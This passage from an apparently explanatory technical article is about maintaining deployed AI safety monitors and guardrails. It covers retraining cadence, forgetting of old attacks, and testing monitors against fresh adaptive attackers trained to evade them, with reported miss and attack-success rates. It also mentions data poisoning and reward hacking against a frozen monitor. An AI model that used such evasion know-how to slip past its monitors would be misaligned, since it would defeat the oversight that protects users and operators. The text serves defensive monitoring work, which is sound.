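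The decline is also hard to measure. Reviewers mostly see what the monitor flagged, so they find its false alarms and not its misses. To estimate recall, they have to read a random sample of the traffic it passed. If one passed request in 1,000 is harmful, they will read about 1,000 requests for each harmful one they find. Concentrating on unusual requests takes less time, but it overlooks harmful requests that look ordinary.

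### When corrections make things worse

Retraining changes the monitor, and people then change what they send. Users reword requests that the new version blocks, and some attackers give up or try something else. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) introduced a general theory of this effect. As with reward models, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to a stable monitor by at most the contraction factor εb/m, where ε is how far the traffic shifts for each unit of change in the monitor, and b and m describe the monitor's loss as before.

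If the distance shrinks by a factor of 0.8 each round, 11% of it remains after ten rounds. If each round multiplies it by 1.2, it grows about sixfold. (A factor above 1 removes the guarantee of convergence but doesn't by itself prove that the gap will grow.)

Training on old data can lower the factor. If half of every training set is a fixed store of past cases, a shift in current traffic moves the training data only half as far. The factor of 1.2 becomes 0.6, and less than 1% of the gap remains after ten rounds. The monitor is more stable but somewhat less accurate on the newest cases, because it is fitted to a mix of old and current traffic.

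Delay causes a separate problem when teams make small adjustments between retrainings. Suppose a team moves the guardrail's blocking threshold a little every day to keep the miss rate on target, and let x be the distance from the right threshold. Each day the team removes a fraction k of the error it measured, but the measurement is D days old:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-k\,x(t-D).$$

The threshold settles only if kD is below π/2. With a delay D of 5 days, k must stay under 0.31 per day. At that limit, the threshold oscillates with a period of 20 days and never settles, because the team is still correcting errors that it has already removed. If the team adjusts the threshold in daily steps, the limit falls slightly, to 0.28. In the continuous version, the threshold avoids overshooting only if kD is at most 1/e, which limits k to about 0.07 per day.

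The danger comes from adding each correction to the last, as with the penalty weights that kept crossing their limits. A monitor retrained on old labels is out of date, but it doesn't accumulate corrections. A team with slow labels should therefore be more careful about daily threshold changes than about retraining.

### Guardrails that keep learning

In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of a guardrail updated in production. Some of them work for Sangfor, which sells the guardrail. It has 1.7 billion parameters and went through six published rounds of updates between April and June 2026, three for new styles of attack and three for new kinds of harmful content.

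An update round starts when security staff confirm that a new threat is getting past the guardrail and collect at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples based on them, and checks remove the mislabelled ones. The system trains a new guardrail from the base model on the data kept from all rounds. It measures quality with the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct and has a maximum of 100. A new version goes live only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, the system generates new data. If it scores at least 90 but still fails the release test, the system corrects it with a stage of reinforcement learning.

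A round took 16 hours, or 24 with the corrective stage, including about two hours of human work. The same work had taken 40 to 90 hours by hand. Over two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats, and staff took over the other after the system failed on it twice. The hours above are counted from when staff confirm a threat, so they leave out the days it may have gone unnoticed. In the staleness calculation, the system has cut the time to train a fix to less than a day, and most of the remaining delay is probably the time taken to discover the threat.

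After the sixth round, the guardrail had forgotten very little, with its F1 score on each threat within 0.6 points of the score when it first learned that threat. The release rule would have allowed much more forgetting, because it compares each version only with the one before. The score on the first threat could have fallen 5 points in each of the five later rounds, or 25 points in total, without breaking the rule. The score on one general safety benchmark did fall from 77.8 to 73.8 in a single round before recovering to 76.8.

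The choice of training examples mattered too. On a new threat, the old guardrail tended to err in one direction. It missed 57% of harmful requests about gambling, but with one new attack style it blocked 67% of harmless requests. Ming and colleagues kept every example that the guardrail classified wrongly or with low confidence, and added some easy ones, mostly from whichever class (harmful or harmless) it handled better. F1 scores for these two threats were 98.6 and 98.4, compared with 90.1 and 89.4 without the easy examples, so a team that retrains only on its monitor's mistakes may be discarding useful data.

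*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a lighter design that starts updates automatically. A model with 137 million parameters flags a prompt as unfamiliar if the model's internal representation of it is far from those of the training prompts. The model then updates on that prompt, changing only a small set of added weights. In a simulation with ten types of attack, it needed a median of two updates to reach its best defence rate against a new type, although the hardest type took 38. Its F1 score on ordinary prompts stayed at about 85, compared with 80 when the updates changed all the weights.

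These results don't show whether the guardrail still blocks older attacks after later updates. In the main experiment, Yang and colleagues reset it to its original weights before each new attack type. In a further run, it learned all ten types in sequence and blocked 100% of the test attacks, but each type was tested right after its own update. The updates contained only attacks, so a guardrail could do well on them by learning to block anything unfamiliar, and the tests on ordinary prompts would not reveal this.

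Automatic triggers can also miss new threats that look like ordinary text. When Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on six threats, it never reacted to two of the new kinds of harmful content, and its F1 scores on them were 18.8 and 70.1. They attribute this to the requests' resemblance to ordinary text, which is plausible, although they chose the threats and ran the comparison themselves. Their system also searches for unusual clusters of traffic. It escalates a cluster only once it has 30 members, and a person then makes the decision. They keep this step partly to stop attackers from feeding the guardrail misleading examples.

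### Forgetting old attacks

Image classifiers provide a clearer test of forgetting. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) introduced four kinds of image manipulation attack one after another and updated a classifier after each. Training only on the second attack reduced accuracy under the first from 69.7% to 45.5%. Training only on the third then reduced accuracy under the second from 54.5% to 11.2%.

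They reduced the damage with a penalty on how far an attack can move the classifier's raw outputs. If d₁ and d₂ are the average largest movements that two attacks can cause, and L₁ and L₂ are the classifier's losses under them, then

$$L_1-L_2\le M\,(d_1+d_2)+\text{sampling error},$$

where M measures how sharply the loss responds to the outputs. A classifier whose outputs barely move under either attack can't do much worse under one than under the other. With the penalty in both the initial training and the update, accuracy under the first attack fell only from 69.8% to 62.2%. The idea is close to the gradient penalties that damp a GAN's discriminator, since both limit how sharply a score can change.

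The penalty alone was not enough over several updates. The next table gives accuracy after the fourth attack. "Worst case" counts an image as correct only if the classifier gets it right under all four attacks.

| Method of updating | Second attack | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| New attack only | 3.9% | 2.5% |
| New attack only, with penalty | 25.8% | 19.2% |
| Old and new attacks | 44.8% | 29.4% |
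| Old and new attacks, with penalty | 58.5% | 34.9% |

Replaying old attacks helped more than the penalty, and combining them worked best of these four. Training from scratch on all the attacks is a serious alternative. Its strongest version reached 37.4% in the worst case in this test, though it took 61 hours instead of 27. Training from scratch also did better than updating on two other image collections. This supports Ming and colleagues' decision to start from the base model each time, at least for a guardrail small enough to retrain in six hours.

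### Testing with a fresh opponent

Testing a monitor on past attacks measures how well it handles opponents that have stopped adapting. To test it against an opponent that is still adapting, a developer can freeze the monitor before release, train a new opponent against it and measure the *miss rate*, the share of harmful cases the monitor fails to catch. The opponent must be new because one that trained alongside the monitor may have converged on behaviour the monitor already detects.

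In *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) ran this test on detectors of state-backed propaganda accounts. A detector reads an account's posts one by one and decides whether to wait, flag the account or pass it. Its opponents are simulated accounts that learn to avoid being flagged. Tian and Rizoiu froze four detectors and trained new opponents against each for 100 updates, from three starting points and with five random seeds. The ranges below cover the three starting points.

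| How the detector was trained | Miss rate, original opponents | Miss rate, fresh opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Archived campaigns only | 28–46% | 52–81% |
| With one kind of adaptive opponent | 19–33% | 31–64% |
| On ten opponents in random order | 17–22% | 26–37% |
| On ten opponents, easiest first | 12–16% | 18–23% |

Every detector did worse against fresh opponents, and the weakest declined the most. After only 14 updates, one group of fresh opponents got past the detector trained on archives more than half the time. The detector trained with one kind of opponent missed 31% of fresh opponents that had the same starting point as that kind, but 64% of those with a different one. All four detectors had similar false-alarm rates, from 10% to 13%, so the better ones weren't simply flagging more accounts.

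The advantage also carried over to real data: on archived campaigns by states that were absent from training, the last detector had an F1 score of 81, compared with 62 for the first. Still, these results cover only social-media accounts and 100 updates, and a determined attacker may take longer and find more ways to evade detection. Running the same comparison for a language-model guardrail would require a language model that writes requests as the opponent, and nobody seems to have published one.

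In a study of safety training, Liu and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a frozen model used a single tactic in 86% of its attacks. When the model kept learning too, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks. A single new attacker trained against a frozen monitor will therefore probably find one weakness and keep exploiting it, so a tester should train several attackers from different starting points.

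A tester should also use attack methods from outside the project. Paulus and colleagues' attacker succeeded 11.3% of the time against the model it had trained with, but the most successful of three outside methods succeeded 25.3% of the time. They had deliberately left that kind of method out of the training. All three outside methods had succeeded 45% to 62% of the time against the original model, so the training had still helped a great deal against them.

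Wen and colleagues saved attackers and defenders at different stages of training and tested them against each other. The attackers improved at first, but further progress became increasingly difficult, which Wen and colleagues interpret as the game approaching an equilibrium. Five outside attack methods still succeeded against their model between 11% and 55% of the time. The pair had settled because this attacker had stopped finding new attacks that worked, even though other methods could still find them.

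Whether the attacker needs to keep learning during training is less clear. In Paulus and colleagues' study, keeping the attacker fixed raised the success rate of attacks from 8.5% to 16.6% on one test but only from 4.7% to 5.1% on another. Liu and colleagues' model quickly became almost perfect against a fixed set of attacks, but attacks in an outside test succeeded 50.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% after training with an adaptive attacker. In Wen and colleagues' study, keeping the attacker fixed made the model safer but less useful. The success rate of attacks fell from 19.8% to 12.7%, but the model answered only 81.2% of a set of harmless requests instead of 94.5%.

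In Paulus and colleagues' tests, damping mattered more than the attacker's learning. They generated training data with moving averages of both models' weights, so each model learned from slower-changing versions of itself and its opponent. Without the averages, attacks on the first test succeeded 49.5% of the time instead of 8.5%. These averages affect training, unlike a GAN's averaged generator, which developers use only for release.

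In all three studies, the defender is the policy, and a fixed model judges it. Applying their results to a separate guardrail that keeps learning is an inference.

### An order of work

A team that maintains a deployed monitor could follow the steps below in order. They combine the evidence above with ordinary engineering practice, but no study has tested the whole sequence.

1. Measure both speeds. For the monitor, record the time from the first missed case to a released fix, and separate discovery, labelling, training and review. For the other side, score fresh labelled traffic with an old frozen version and see how fast its recall falls.

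2. Set the cadence from the largest loss of recall that is acceptable. In the staleness example, keeping the peak loss below 5 points requires r(D + T) to be below 5, so the team must retrain at least every 7.5 days. If the answer is negative, only faster labels can help. Dai and colleagues suggest setting two limits, a looser one for a fixed grace period after a new attack appears and a stricter one afterwards.

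3. Replay old cases in every update, and relabel them when the rules change. The image-classifier results support replay for monitors that meet one attack after another.

4. Test for regressions on each old threat separately, and compare the new version with the best earlier score as well as the latest one. The test sets need to be large enough. A recall of 95% measured on 100 cases has a standard error of about 2.2 points, which can hide a real loss, while 1,000 cases reduce it to 0.7. Include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, then run the fresh-opponent test.

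5. Stage the release. Let the new version score live traffic without blocking anything, and have reviewers read the cases where it disagrees with the old one. Then let it act on a small share of traffic. Detecting a rise in false alarms from 1% to 1.5% takes roughly 7,700 harmless requests for each version, so a busy service can find out within hours.

6. Keep a version to roll back to, with its thresholds and training data. Training each version from the base model makes this easier, because a bad round leaves no trace in the next one. Before relying on the old version, check which recent attacks it would let through again.

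A team should sometimes freeze the monitor, stopping updates and keeping the last good version running. One sign that a freeze is needed is a miss rate or false-alarm rate that swings more widely with each update. Another is a sudden batch of similar reports from a few accounts, which may be an attempt to poison the training data. The team should also freeze the monitor if the evaluation monitor gets worse while the updated monitor reports improvement, or if reviewers start to disagree about the labels.

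At 0.4 points a day, freezing the monitor for ten days lowers recall by another 4 points, so the team should set a date to review the freeze. If the team also uses the monitor's scores to train a policy, it should pause that training to avoid reward hacking against a fixed monitor.
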